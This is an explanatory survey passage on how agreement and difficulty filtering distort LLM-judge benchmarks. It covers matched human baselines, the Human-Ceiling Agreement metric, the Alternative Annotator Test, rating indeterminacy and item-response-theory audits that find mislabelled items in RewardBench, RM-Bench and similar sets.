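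## Keeping only the items that annotators or models agree on

When annotators or models disagree about an item, a benchmark developer can settle the label or drop the item. High-confidence filtering keeps only items whose labels reach a set level of agreement. The remaining labels are more reliable, but clear items also tend to be easy, and a benchmark full of easy items cannot separate good judges from mediocre ones. Some developers therefore keep the items that are hard for models instead. This tends to bring back wrong and debatable labels, because a correct answer is counted as a failure when the label is wrong.

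### Two models that agree on every claim

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that detect false claims in a model's answer. Four small open models answered factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German, and a program split each answer into short claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labelled every claim as correct or incorrect, using passages from a relevant Wikipedia page. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims.

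Two people labelled random samples of claims to test the effect of the filtering. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.80 on 511 claims sampled before filtering and 0.92 on 865 sampled after. The two samples came from different answers, but the gain is large enough that it is probably real.

Higher agreement between people does not mean that the models' labels are right. After filtering, kappa between the models' labels and each of the two people's labels was only 0.82 and 0.85. If about 30% of the claims are false, as the benchmark's statistics suggest, each person disagreed with the models' labels on 6% to 8% of claims, but with the other person on only about 3%. Some errors that both models made therefore probably remain. Dentan and colleagues note that the remaining disagreements often arose when the Wikipedia page lacked the necessary information. Both models worked from the same passages,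 so a gap there could mislead both, whereas the human annotators could look at other pages.

The filter also removed long answers more often than short ones, because a single disputed claim removed the whole answer. If two models have a 95% chance of agreeing on each claim, independently of the other claims, an answer with four claims has an 81% chance of being kept and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. MUCH kept 76% of the answers but only 61% of the claims. Subtracting the kept answers from the total gives an average of about 8.5 claims per removed answer, twice the average of 4.3 for kept answers. The paper reports an average of 5.3 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering. Because MUCH scores each claim separately, the researchers could have removed only the disputed claims and kept the rest of each answer.

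### Vague criteria and split votes

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 pairs of responses that can be text, images, video, audio or 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the judge decides which response better meets it. Three PhD students wrote the criteria and then independently labelled each pair, with ties allowed.

The researchers dropped 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. The paper gives the total as 38%, so both percentages are apparently shares of the original set, which would have had about 6,000 items.

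Dropping items with vague criteria and dropping items with split votes have different side effects. A criterion such as "Which video is nicer?" leaves each annotator to supply a standard, so even careful annotators may disagree. A researcher can spot this by reading the criterion, without looking at any votes, and could often rewrite it instead of dropping the item. Dropping items with split votes automatically raises the measured agreement, even if the annotators were guessing.

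It therefore matters when researchers calculate agreement. Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 but do not state whether they calculated it before or after removing the split votes. If they calculated it before, it describes how well the annotators agreed on the full range of items. If they calculated it after, even the selected items only just pass Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

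### What agreement filters leave out

Items that people disagree about are often concentrated in a few categories. Yang and colleagues left 465 disputed replies out of the judges' scores. These are only 1.2% of C-SafeQA, so the effect on overall accuracy is small. But 365 of them come from two kinds of encoded text, so the scores on those two kinds cover only the replies that the labelling process could settle, which are probably the clearer ones.

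A benchmark can leave encoded replies out of its scoring when experts could not agree on how to label them, but a deployed safety filter has to either block them or let them through. The disputed replies are still in the dataset, so other researchers can at least count how often each judge flags them.

Agreement filters can also raise judges' scores considerably. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a set of conversations by professional script writers. For each turn, five annotators compared a model's next line with the writer's own, rating how similar the two were in content and style and whether the model's line was a reasonable continuation. All five agreed on only about 25% of items, and average kappa was 0.33. The researchers then sorted the items into agreement tiers and measured how often an LLM judge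 gave the label with the most votes.

| Annotators who chose the winning label | Judge with yes-or-no verdicts | Judge with ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

The paper does not give the sizes of the two lower tiers, but if the top tier holds a quarter of the items, the yes-or-no judge matched between 80% and 83% of all labels. The same judge would score 93% on a benchmark that kept only the unanimous items.

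Some of that increase is legitimate, because a label that only two of five annotators chose may be close to arbitrary, and a judge that disagrees with it has not necessarily made a mistake. But the unanimous items are probably also easier, and the table does not separate these two effects. Sorting items by the annotators' own votes also biases comparisons between judges and people. Publishing the score for each tier, as Subasic and colleagues do, is more informative than publishing only the score on the filtered items.

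### Keeping the items that models get wrong

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) filtered for difficulty in *VL-RewardBench*. They began with existing datasets of paired responses to questions about images, with the preferred response in each pair marked. Four small models judged every pair three times, with the responses in random order. The researchers kept a pair only if every model's majority verdict contradicted the existing label, which left 3,785 pairs. They argued that when several small models all fail on a pair, the cause is more likely to be a basic limitation of such models than a quirk of one of them.

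A wrong label would also make all four models appear to fail, so people had to check the pairs. Three authors examined each pair, and two others reviewed what was left. They discarded pairs if the "preferred" response was worse or if both responses were wrong. They also removed pairs that differed only in style, had poor images or required specialist knowledge. At about 65 seconds per pair, a single pass through all 3,785 would take around 68 hours.

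Only 932 pairs, about a quarter, passed the human check. Li and colleagues do not break down the 2,853 removals by reason, so the number of wrong labels among them is unknown. But without this check, three quarters of the pairs would have been ones they considered unfit for testing a judge. The finished benchmark also has 318 reasoning pairs, which did not go through the small-model filter.

The filter made the benchmark hard. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs from the same mix of tasks, but on VL-RewardBench Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 58%. A score on a set like this is therefore a poor estimate of how often a judge errs in ordinary use, but it can still be useful for comparing judges. Across six judges, the VL-RewardBench score correlated above 0.9 with how much each judge improved a model's exam results by picking the best of eight answers.

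The comparison is less fair to models used in the filtering. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A low score was expected because most of the benchmark consists of pairs it had already got wrong. But Phi-3.5-Vision, which was not used in the filtering, also scored 28%, so small models seem to share many of these mistakes.

### Why hard items are so often mislabelled

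A simple calculation shows how quickly wrong labels build up. Suppose a pool has 10,000 items and 3% of the labels are wrong. A good model fails 90% of the 300 mislabelled items, because it usually gives the right answer and the benchmark marks it wrong. It also fails 5% of the 9,700 correctly labelled items. That makes 270 failures due to wrong labels and 485 real mistakes, so

270 / (270 + 485) = 36%

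of the failures are label errors. A developer who keeps only the failures has turned a pool with 3% wrong labels into a benchmark with 36%.

A stricter filter increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose the developer keeps only items that a second model also fails. If that model fails 90% of the 270 mislabelled items and half of the other 485, about half of the remaining labels are wrong. A better first model also increases the share. If it had failed only 2% of the correctly labelled items, 58% of its failures would have been label errors.

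*Hard or Mislabeled?*, the November 2026 study that used control images to estimate an annotator's error rate, measured this effect on ImageNet. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Two teams have each relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so the study could apply different filters and count the wrong labels among the images each filter kept. The table uses the more recent relabelling.

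| Images kept | Share of images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11% |
| Those that one older classifier gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that four models all get wrong | 10.8% | 41% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, about a fifth of the mislabelled images passed the strictest filter, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Many of the other images that passed had debatable labels, because they showed several objects and the label named only one. Only 11% of the images that passed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the classifiers recognised, which is what a developer filtering for difficulty hopes to find. The other relabelling is stricter and puts the share of wrong labels at 69% instead of 61%.

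The study also ranked the images by the probability the classifiers gave to the existing label, which is a common way to search for label errors. When it took the same number of images from the low-probability end of that ranking, 58% had wrong labels. Filtering for difficulty therefore selects images in almost the same way as searching for label errors, but the developer keeps the selected images.

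Published benchmarks have the same problem to different degrees. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that CLIP, a well-known model, misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops. Even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring models on those images against corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by no more than two places.

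ImageNet-A, another set of images that classifiers get wrong, has only about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet. One likely reason is that people picked clear pictures of single objects after the filtering. Another is that the classifiers could choose among only 200 classes. In the study's tests, restrictions like this led to fewer wrong labels than the strictness of the filter would suggest.

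These results are for image classifiers, and the effect on a judge benchmark depends on how accurate the filtering models are. A judge that guesses on pairwise items fails half of them whether or not the labels are right, so wrong labels are no more common among its failures than in the original pool. As judges become more accurate, wrong labels make up a larger share of their failures. Developers who use the best available judges to find hard items therefore have the most reason to check the labels on those items.

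*RankJudge* (2026) uses difficulty ratings to remove noisy items from a benchmark and has people check the result. The check is important because a high difficulty rating alone does not distinguish a hard item from a mislabelled one. An item that strong judges failed and weak judges passed would be more suspicious, but somebody would still have to read it to find out why the strong judges failed.

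### Filtering before anyone has labelled

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of filter. It succeeds Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark and has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: creating images, editing images, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. On the first three tasks, nine models judged each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. The researchers dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or more of the 18) were the same.

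No person had labelled the pairs at this stage, so the rule measures whether the models agree, not whether they are right. It would have dropped a pair as "easy" if all nine models made the same mistake on it, which loses some of the most interesting items. But the rule also avoids the problem in the previous calculation. Li and colleagues kept pairs on which models contradicted an existing label, so they were bound to collect wrong labels. A filter that uses no labels cannot favour wrong ones, though it does favour pairs that divide the models, and some of those are likely to divide people too.

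Hu and colleagues dealt with this by filtering again after three professional annotators had rated each remaining pair. They dropped a pair if the highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was between 3.0 and 4.0, or if the majority vote was a tie. About half of the 5,900 rated pairs remained.

The paper describes the rating scale as having seven points, but the form it reproduces has only six options, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The cut-offs also make more sense with six, because 3.0 to 4.0 is then the exact middle. If the scale had six points, the first rule was very lenient, since it removed a pair only if one annotator strongly preferred A and another strongly preferred B. The other two rules would then have accounted for most of the removed pairs.

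The benchmark also scores all nine filtering models as judges. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not one of the nine, came first on all three filtered tasks, one to four points ahead of the next-best judge. The filter may have helped it slightly. But the nine models are probably at much less of a disadvantage than Qwen2-VL-7B was on VL-RewardBench, because Hu and colleagues did not select pairs that any particular model had got wrong.

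### How accurate people are on the filtered pairs

Hu and colleagues report that people are over 90% accurate, while the best judge they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 76% across the four tasks. The human figure appears to come from agreement between annotators on the three filtered tasks, which was 95.6% excluding ties. The paper describes no separate test in which people judged the finished pairs.

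The 95.6% agreement rate is therefore for pairs that the researchers had kept partly because the annotators agreed. The company that supplied the annotators had also flagged disagreements for review, and its reviewers changed some of the ratings. On the reasoning task, the researchers accepted a response as preferred only if all three annotators approved its reasoning, so the annotators necessarily agreed about those responses.

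Keeping only the items that annotators agree on can make labels look more reliable than they are, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of the pairs in a pool are clear, and each annotator picks the better response in 95% of them, while the other half are toss-ups. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which three annotators agree, about 55% of the pool remains, and agreement on those pairs is 100%. But 23% of them are toss-ups on which the three annotators agreed by chance, and a fourth annotator would match the labels only about 85% of the time.

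Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses different filters, so 85% is not an estimate of human accuracy on it. People may well be better than Gemini 3 Pro at these tasks, but the gap is probably smaller than the published one. To measure the gap, the researchers would need new annotators to judge the finished pairs under the same conditions as the models, with no ratings removed or corrected.

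## Comparing a judge with people who disagree with each other

Developers often defend an LLM judge by saying that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The claim goes back to the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 matched people's votes slightly more often than they matched each other. Several later studies compare the judge with a pooled label (the majority, median or mean of several people's ratings), but compare people with each other one at a time. This favours the judge, because pooling cancels out many individual mistakes and so makes the label easier to match.

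### How a pooled label flatters the judge

Suppose every item has a correct yes-or-no label, each person gets it right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The majority of five people is right on 94.2% of items. A judge that is right 80% of the time, exactly like a person, matches that majority on

0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 76.5%

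of items. It seems to beat people by more than eight points without being any better than they are. Even a judge that is right only 70% of the time would match the majority on 68% of items, and a developer could then report that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

The remedy is to score a person against the same target as the judge. A sixth person, scored against the majority label from the same five people, would also get 76.5%, and the judge's lead would disappear. The held-out person's score is the matched human baseline.

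### Three software benchmarks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this baseline to three software-engineering benchmarks. The first has 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, with three ratings each for content, conciseness and fluency. The second has 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on their code changes. Six people rated how well each message explains what changed and why. The third has 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students rated for readability. For each benchmark, the study used the judge that had done best in the original study, which was GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

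The matched baseline compares each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings. The judge is compared with the median of all the raters. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the results.

| Benchmark and criterion | Judge and pooled label | People with each other | Matched human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
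| Java summaries, content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On "why" and readability, the judge scores above the usual human figure but below the matched baseline. Across all nine combinations of criterion and language in the study, the judge is below the matched baseline by 0.03 to 0.30. He et al. also compared the judge with each rater individually, without pooling. People again did better in all nine comparisons, though the difference on readability could be due to chance.

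The matched baseline needs at least four raters. With three, the held-out person's rating is compared with the median of only two others, which is hardly less noisy than a single rating. The baselines for the summaries are therefore close to the ordinary human figures.

### When the judge seems to win on disputed items

Averages over a whole benchmark mix clear items with disputed ones, so He and colleagues also sorted the items into agreement tiers. On half of the commit messages, the six ratings for "why" were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On these 200 messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63 and people's agreement with each other was 0.40, which gave GPT-4 a lead of 0.24 before rounding. The lead shrank to 0.06 against the matched baseline of 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant.

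Even the matched baseline is unfair to people here, because their own ratings decide which messages count as disputed. Suppose five people give a message a 4 and the sixth misreads it and gives it a 1. That mistake puts the message in the disputed tier, where it lowers the human score. GPT-4's mistakes can't move a message into that tier, because its ratings aren't used to sort the messages.

To remove this effect, the researchers split the six raters into two groups of three. One group sorted the messages into tiers, and the other supplied both the pooled label and the human baseline. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. In another check, five raters sorted the messages and supplied the label, and the sixth was 0.04 ahead of GPT-4, again within the margin of error. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 over individual raters, but that comparison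 does not correct for the sorting.

The effect is larger for the Java summaries. On 23 of them, all three raters gave different ratings for content. Human agreement on these summaries is close to zero because of how the researchers chose them, and GPT-4-turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43. Three raters are too few to split into groups, so He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed, and used those two for the label and the baseline. The held-out rater led by 0.48. Each rater took this role in turn, so the lead cannot mean that the held-out rater was better than the other two.

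The leads of 0.43 and 0.48 come from different sets of summaries, because two raters disagree more often than three raters all disagree with one another. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 on the same summaries and against the same two raters, so it followed those raters less closely than a third person did. The Python results were similar, with leads of 0.39 for the person and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo.

Sorting has the opposite effect on items where everyone agrees. The human score on those items is 1.00 by definition, so any judge that makes a mistake scores lower. When the held-out rater's labels were not used in the sorting, human agreement on unanimous commit messages fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower than humans, but the sorting had caused part of the original gap.

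### More recent judges on the same items

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Over all items, each scored significantly below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons. They were not clearly better than the older judges. For "what", they scored 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4, but for "why" they scored 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75. Two systems in which several agents judge together did no better overall, although one, CodeVisionary, roughly matched people on conciseness.

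These results probably understate the newer models' performance. The comparison favors the older judges because the researchers reused prompts from the original studies, which had picked the model and prompt that agreed best with these same ratings.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

A developer who wants to rank many judges needs one number for each, and He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It uses three average distances for each item:

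- C is the distance between two people's ratings.
- D is the distance between the judge's rating and a person's.
- R is the distance between a person's rating and a random one, drawn according to how often people use each score.

The item's weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative. The score is then

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C).

A judge scores 0 if it does no better than random ratings, and 1 if it is as close to people as they are to each other.

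The paper gives an example with three items on a five-point scale, where people use all five scores equally often. Three people rate the first item 5, 5, 5, the second 4, 4, 3 and the third 1, 3, 5. The items get weights of 2, 0.67 and 0, the last because its ratings are further from each other than from random ratings. If the judge rates the other two items 4 each, its HCA is 0.60.

On the middle item, the judge's 4 is an average of 0.33 points from the three ratings, while the raters are an average of 0.67 points from each other. The judge does better than a typical person just by choosing the most common rating. A judge that always predicts the consensus can therefore score above 1, and the paper warns that such a score does not show better judgement.

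The disputed "why" items make up 50% of the commit-message benchmark but only 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on "why", while the three newer models scored 0.75 to 0.80. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the newer models scored between −0.32 and −0.42, which means their ratings were further from the human ratings than random ratings were. This suggests that they use the scale differently from the human raters, perhaps by being stricter. On readability, the students disagreed so much that random ratings were almost as close to the students' ratings as those were to each other. Most judges' confidence intervals overlap on readability, so a ranking would mean little.

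### A test for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to use, which HCA does not. Like HCA, the test leaves out one person at a time, but it compares the judge and that person on each item separately.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each labelled the same 100 replies as helpful or unhelpful. For each reply, the researcher counts how many of Ben's and Carla's labels the judge matches, and how many Ana matches. Say the judge does at least as well as Ana on 84% of replies, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The figures add up to more than 100% because ties count for both.

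The judge can win against Ana with a lower figure than hers, because the test subtracts a margin, ε, from her figure to allow for the cost of human work. The judge wins if its figure is significantly higher than what remains. The researcher repeats this for Ben and Carla, corrects for having run three tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators. With a margin of 20 points, the judge in this example would comfortably win against Ana. With a margin of 10 points, its 84% is above the required 78%, but 100 replies are too few for the difference to be significant. If the results for Ben and Carla were the same, the judge would need nearly 300 replies to pass at this margin.

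Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They recommend at least three annotators and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, although a margin of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. These are fewer items than in the example because many of the models they tested were closer to the group than the excluded person was.

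They tried the test with six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, in some cases only with worked examples in the prompt. On the tenth, MT-Bench, no model passed against three experts, even with a margin of 0.2, although GPT-4o did at least as well as the excluded person on 77% of items. This result does not settle whether the 2023 claim was right, because the dataset had only 120 items with about two ratings each. Leaving out one person usually left a single rating to compare with.

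Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested margins are also largest when the annotators are experts, because experts cost the most. That may be reasonable for a researcher who wants to label a large dataset cheaply, but it is harder to justify for a benchmark's reference labels, because a wrong label there affects the score of every judge tested.

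Ties cause another problem when one rating is very common. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of news summaries the top score for factual consistency. A small model, Mistral 7B, passed on this criterion largely because it gave the top score so often. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. They also warn that a judge can pass because the annotators it is compared with were careless, so researchers should always report how well the annotators agreed.

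### Judges that agree with people more than people do

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 items. Each annotator and model scored whether an answer matched a reference answer, with half marks for a partial match. The researchers first dropped models whose scores correlated below 0.80 with the annotators' average, which left 36. They then calculated Cohen's kappa between each model and each annotator separately, which removed the advantage a model gets from being compared with their average. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801.

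The study calls 23 models "human-like", because their kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average, and four "super-consistent", because theirs was further above it. These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The standard deviation is calculated from only three pairs of annotators, and the four super-consistent models had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, while GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with 0.806. Some models with a kappa below the human average of 0.801 also have a positive score for their distance from it, which the published formula does not explain.

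Han and colleagues suggest that the super-consistent models may either be more reliable than individual people or miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. The earlier calculation illustrates the first possibility. If people are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80% of items, while they agree with each other on only 68%. Here the annotators had a reference answer to check against, so many of their disagreements were probably mistakes, which favours the first interpretation. The second would be more plausible for a question like whether a joke is offensive.

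### Items with several defensible answers

Even a single rater may find more than one answer to an item reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the instructions are vague or the item lacks context. For example, the comment "nice work, genius" may be toxic if it is sarcastic and harmless if it isn't, but a rater who has to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" cannot record that both answers are reasonable.

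One proposal is to ask raters for a response set, meaning every answer that could reasonably apply. Suppose 50% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% accept both. If those 30% have to choose and split evenly, the result is 65% "toxic" and 35% "not toxic". With response sets, 80% of raters accept "toxic" and 50% accept "not toxic". A website that removes comments when at least 70% of people could reasonably call them toxic would remove this one if it used response sets but keep it if it used forced choices.

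Suppose a judge has the same views but always picks "not toxic" when both answers seem reasonable. Its forced choices are 50% "toxic", so it appears to disagree with people when it only breaks ties differently. The forced choices alone are not enough to show this, because a 65% to 35% result could also come from raters who each accept only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task has an option for every possible set. In this example, a "maybe" option would be enough, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

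One study tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 11 rating tasks. It collected both forced choices and response sets from each model, then checked which measure of agreement picked the best judge for filtering content or for estimating how common a property is. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the usual forced-choice measure and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small's filtering decisions matched people's best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse on that measure.

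This example is probably close to a worst case, because the toxicity items were comments on which people had disagreed strongly. Nobody had collected response sets from the human raters, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed them by assuming how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis for a range of rates taken from the models. The differences between models are better established, because the models were asked both to choose one answer and to give every answer they would accept. In judgments of whether a summary was fluent, the estimated chance that a model would also accept the answer it had not chosen ranged from about 10% to 53%.

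Of the usual measures, comparing the full distribution of the judge's forced choices with that of people's worked almost as well as using response sets when few people would have accepted both answers. Comparing only the most common answers did worse even then. Researchers who already have forced choices can also collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then use it to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the experiments, one or two hundred of these paired ratings were enough to come close to the results with full response sets.

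### One label or all the ratings

A single label makes sense when an item has one right answer and most disagreement comes from mistakes. If three people calculate a train's arrival time and one gets it wrong, the wrong answer adds no useful information about the arrival time. A single label also gives every judge the same simple target, and many uses need one decision, such as whether to block a message.

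The case for keeping all the ratings is strongest when the criterion is a matter of taste or the instructions are open to interpretation. If four of seven people prefer one of two workout plans, a single label hides the other three people's preference. He et al. recommend reporting disputed items separately and leaving decisions on them to people.

Developers can publish individual ratings as well as a pooled label. This takes little extra work once the ratings have been collected, and it preserves information that pooling loses. The ratings alone do not show which disagreements are mistakes, but asking raters for response sets, meaning every answer they consider acceptable, on a sample of items would help. A rater who accepts both answers is reporting real ambiguity, but if two raters each insist on a different answer, one of them may have misread the item.

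The larger expense is collecting enough ratings. A benchmark with one rating per item cannot support any claim that a judge matches people, and one with two or three ratings per item supports it only weakly. But a developer needs four or more ratings only for a random sample of items, which is enough to calculate a matched baseline. The remaining items can have fewer.

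## Finding wrong labels in published benchmarks

Outsiders can look for wrong labels in a benchmark by running many models on it and checking which labels strong models contradict more often than weak ones do. They can do this even when the benchmark comes with only its final labels, which don't show where the annotators disagreed.

Land and Bikel used this idea to audit seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four are the judge benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and versions of the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. They used answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, including six reward models, and left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers nearly duplicated another model's.

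### A curve for each item

The audit relies on item response theory, a method from exam research. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. Here the test-takers are models, and a "right" answer is one that matches the label. For a model with ability θ, the probability of a match is

c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

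Each item has its own four parameters:

- b is the difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- a is the discrimination, or how sharply the curve changes around that point.
- c is the floor, the probability that a very weak model matches the label. Guessing would give 50% on a pair, but a tempting wrong reply can push the floor lower.
- d is the ceiling, the probability that an extremely strong model matches the label.

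A hard item with a correct label has a high difficulty parameter b and a ceiling near 1, because a good enough model still gets it right. If the label is wrong, strong models choose the other answer and the ceiling drops towards 0.

Land and Bikel first removed 137 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. They then estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which stronger models tended to do better, so that bad labels would not distort the scale. Finally, they held the abilities fixed and fitted a curve to each of the 19,164 remaining items.

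Ranking the items by their estimated ceilings would be the obvious next step, but it works less well. Most ceilings come out almost exactly at 1, which leaves little to rank, and the fitting program can settle on a poor solution. For one mislabelled item in RewardBench 2, it returned a ceiling of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare the results:

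score = average log-likelihood with d = 0, minus average log-likelihood with d = 1.

The curve can only rise with ability or stay flat when the ceiling is 1, and can only fall or stay flat when it is 0. The audit flags an item when its score is positive, which means the falling curve fits better and stronger models are less likely to match the label.

For example, suppose 50 weaker models match a label half of the time, and 50 stronger ones match it a tenth of the time. The best-fitting curve that never falls is flat at 30%, the overall average, and has an average log-likelihood of −0.611. A falling curve can pass through both 50% and 10%, which gives −0.509. The score is the difference, about 0.10. Over 100 models, the observed answers are about 26,000 times as likely under the falling curve as under the flat one.

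### How often the flags are right

The audit flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it fitted. To find out how many had bad labels, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify each as correctly labelled, mislabelled or subjective (either reply would be acceptable). They gave it arguments from up to three strong models for the label and from up to three for the leading alternative.

Leaving subjective items aside, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% (about 710) were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there are about 18,300 unflagged items, so by this check the audit missed roughly 550 mislabelled or subjective items, around four in ten of the total.

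A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models contradict each label, came close. Its precision in the top 200 was 91.5%, and 78.6% of its top 874 items were mislabelled or subjective. Counting all models equally gave only 73.5% and 66.2%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving strong models more weight, and the curves add a little more. The audit also needs a fairly large panel, because precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 97% with 57, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

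The main weakness of these figures is that a model, GPT-5.4, supplied the labels used to check the method. The audit looks for items on which strong models contradict the label, and GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, reading other strong models' arguments. If they all make the same mistake, both the flag and the check will be wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it hardly changed the ranking and left precision in the top 100 at 98%, but as Land and Bikel acknowledge, this does not rule out mistakes it shares with the rest of the panel.

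They also read all of the roughly 520 items outside GPQA that scored above 0.05. GPT-5.4 had caught many bad labels, but it sometimes upheld a label when "subjective" would have been a fairer verdict. In one item, each reply had to include at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The reply labeled correct has seven valid ones and the main competing reply has eight, yet GPT-5.4 upheld the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts. The precision figures are based on GPT-5.4's verdicts, not on this reading.

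How well a model checks labels can also vary by dataset. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a pair of model judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet, but almost none of those in ImageNet-A.

An earlier audit provides better evidence that answer patterns reveal bad items, because people checked the results. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which models' results correlated poorly with their results on the other questions. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of these questions had real flaws. None of the nine benchmarks evaluates LLM judges. Some of the flaws were in the grading, such as a program that rejected "$7.00" because the answer key had "$7". Truong and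 colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little new information.

### Traps and blind spots

The audit flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it fitted. Experts wrote and validated these questions, so Land and Bikel treat the labels as correct and the flags as false alarms. On these questions, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong option. The same pattern of answers would appear if the stronger models were right and the label were wrong, so one or two of the six may still be real errors, and specialists would have to check. A flag is therefore a reason to read the item, and the share of flagged items is not an error rate.

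The method also cannot score an item on which all the generative models contradict the label, because there is no difference between weak and strong models to measure. Land and Bikel read the 27 such items separately and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective. In one, a user asks how to make escargot. The reply labelled correct is a one-sentence summary, and the rejected reply is a full recipe with quantities, an oven temperature and a baking time.

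### Flagged labels by labelling method

The share of flagged items varies widely with how the developers produced the labels.

| Benchmark and subset | Source of the labels | Items fitted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | GPT-4o planted errors, and people verified the replies | 349 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program tests a stated constraint | 112 | 21% |
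| JudgeBench, knowledge | MMLU-Pro's answer key | 97 | 14% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two models agree | 380 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Most common answer among several models, with a human check of every item | 147 | 9% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Answer key of the MATH set | 3,974 | 1% to 3% |

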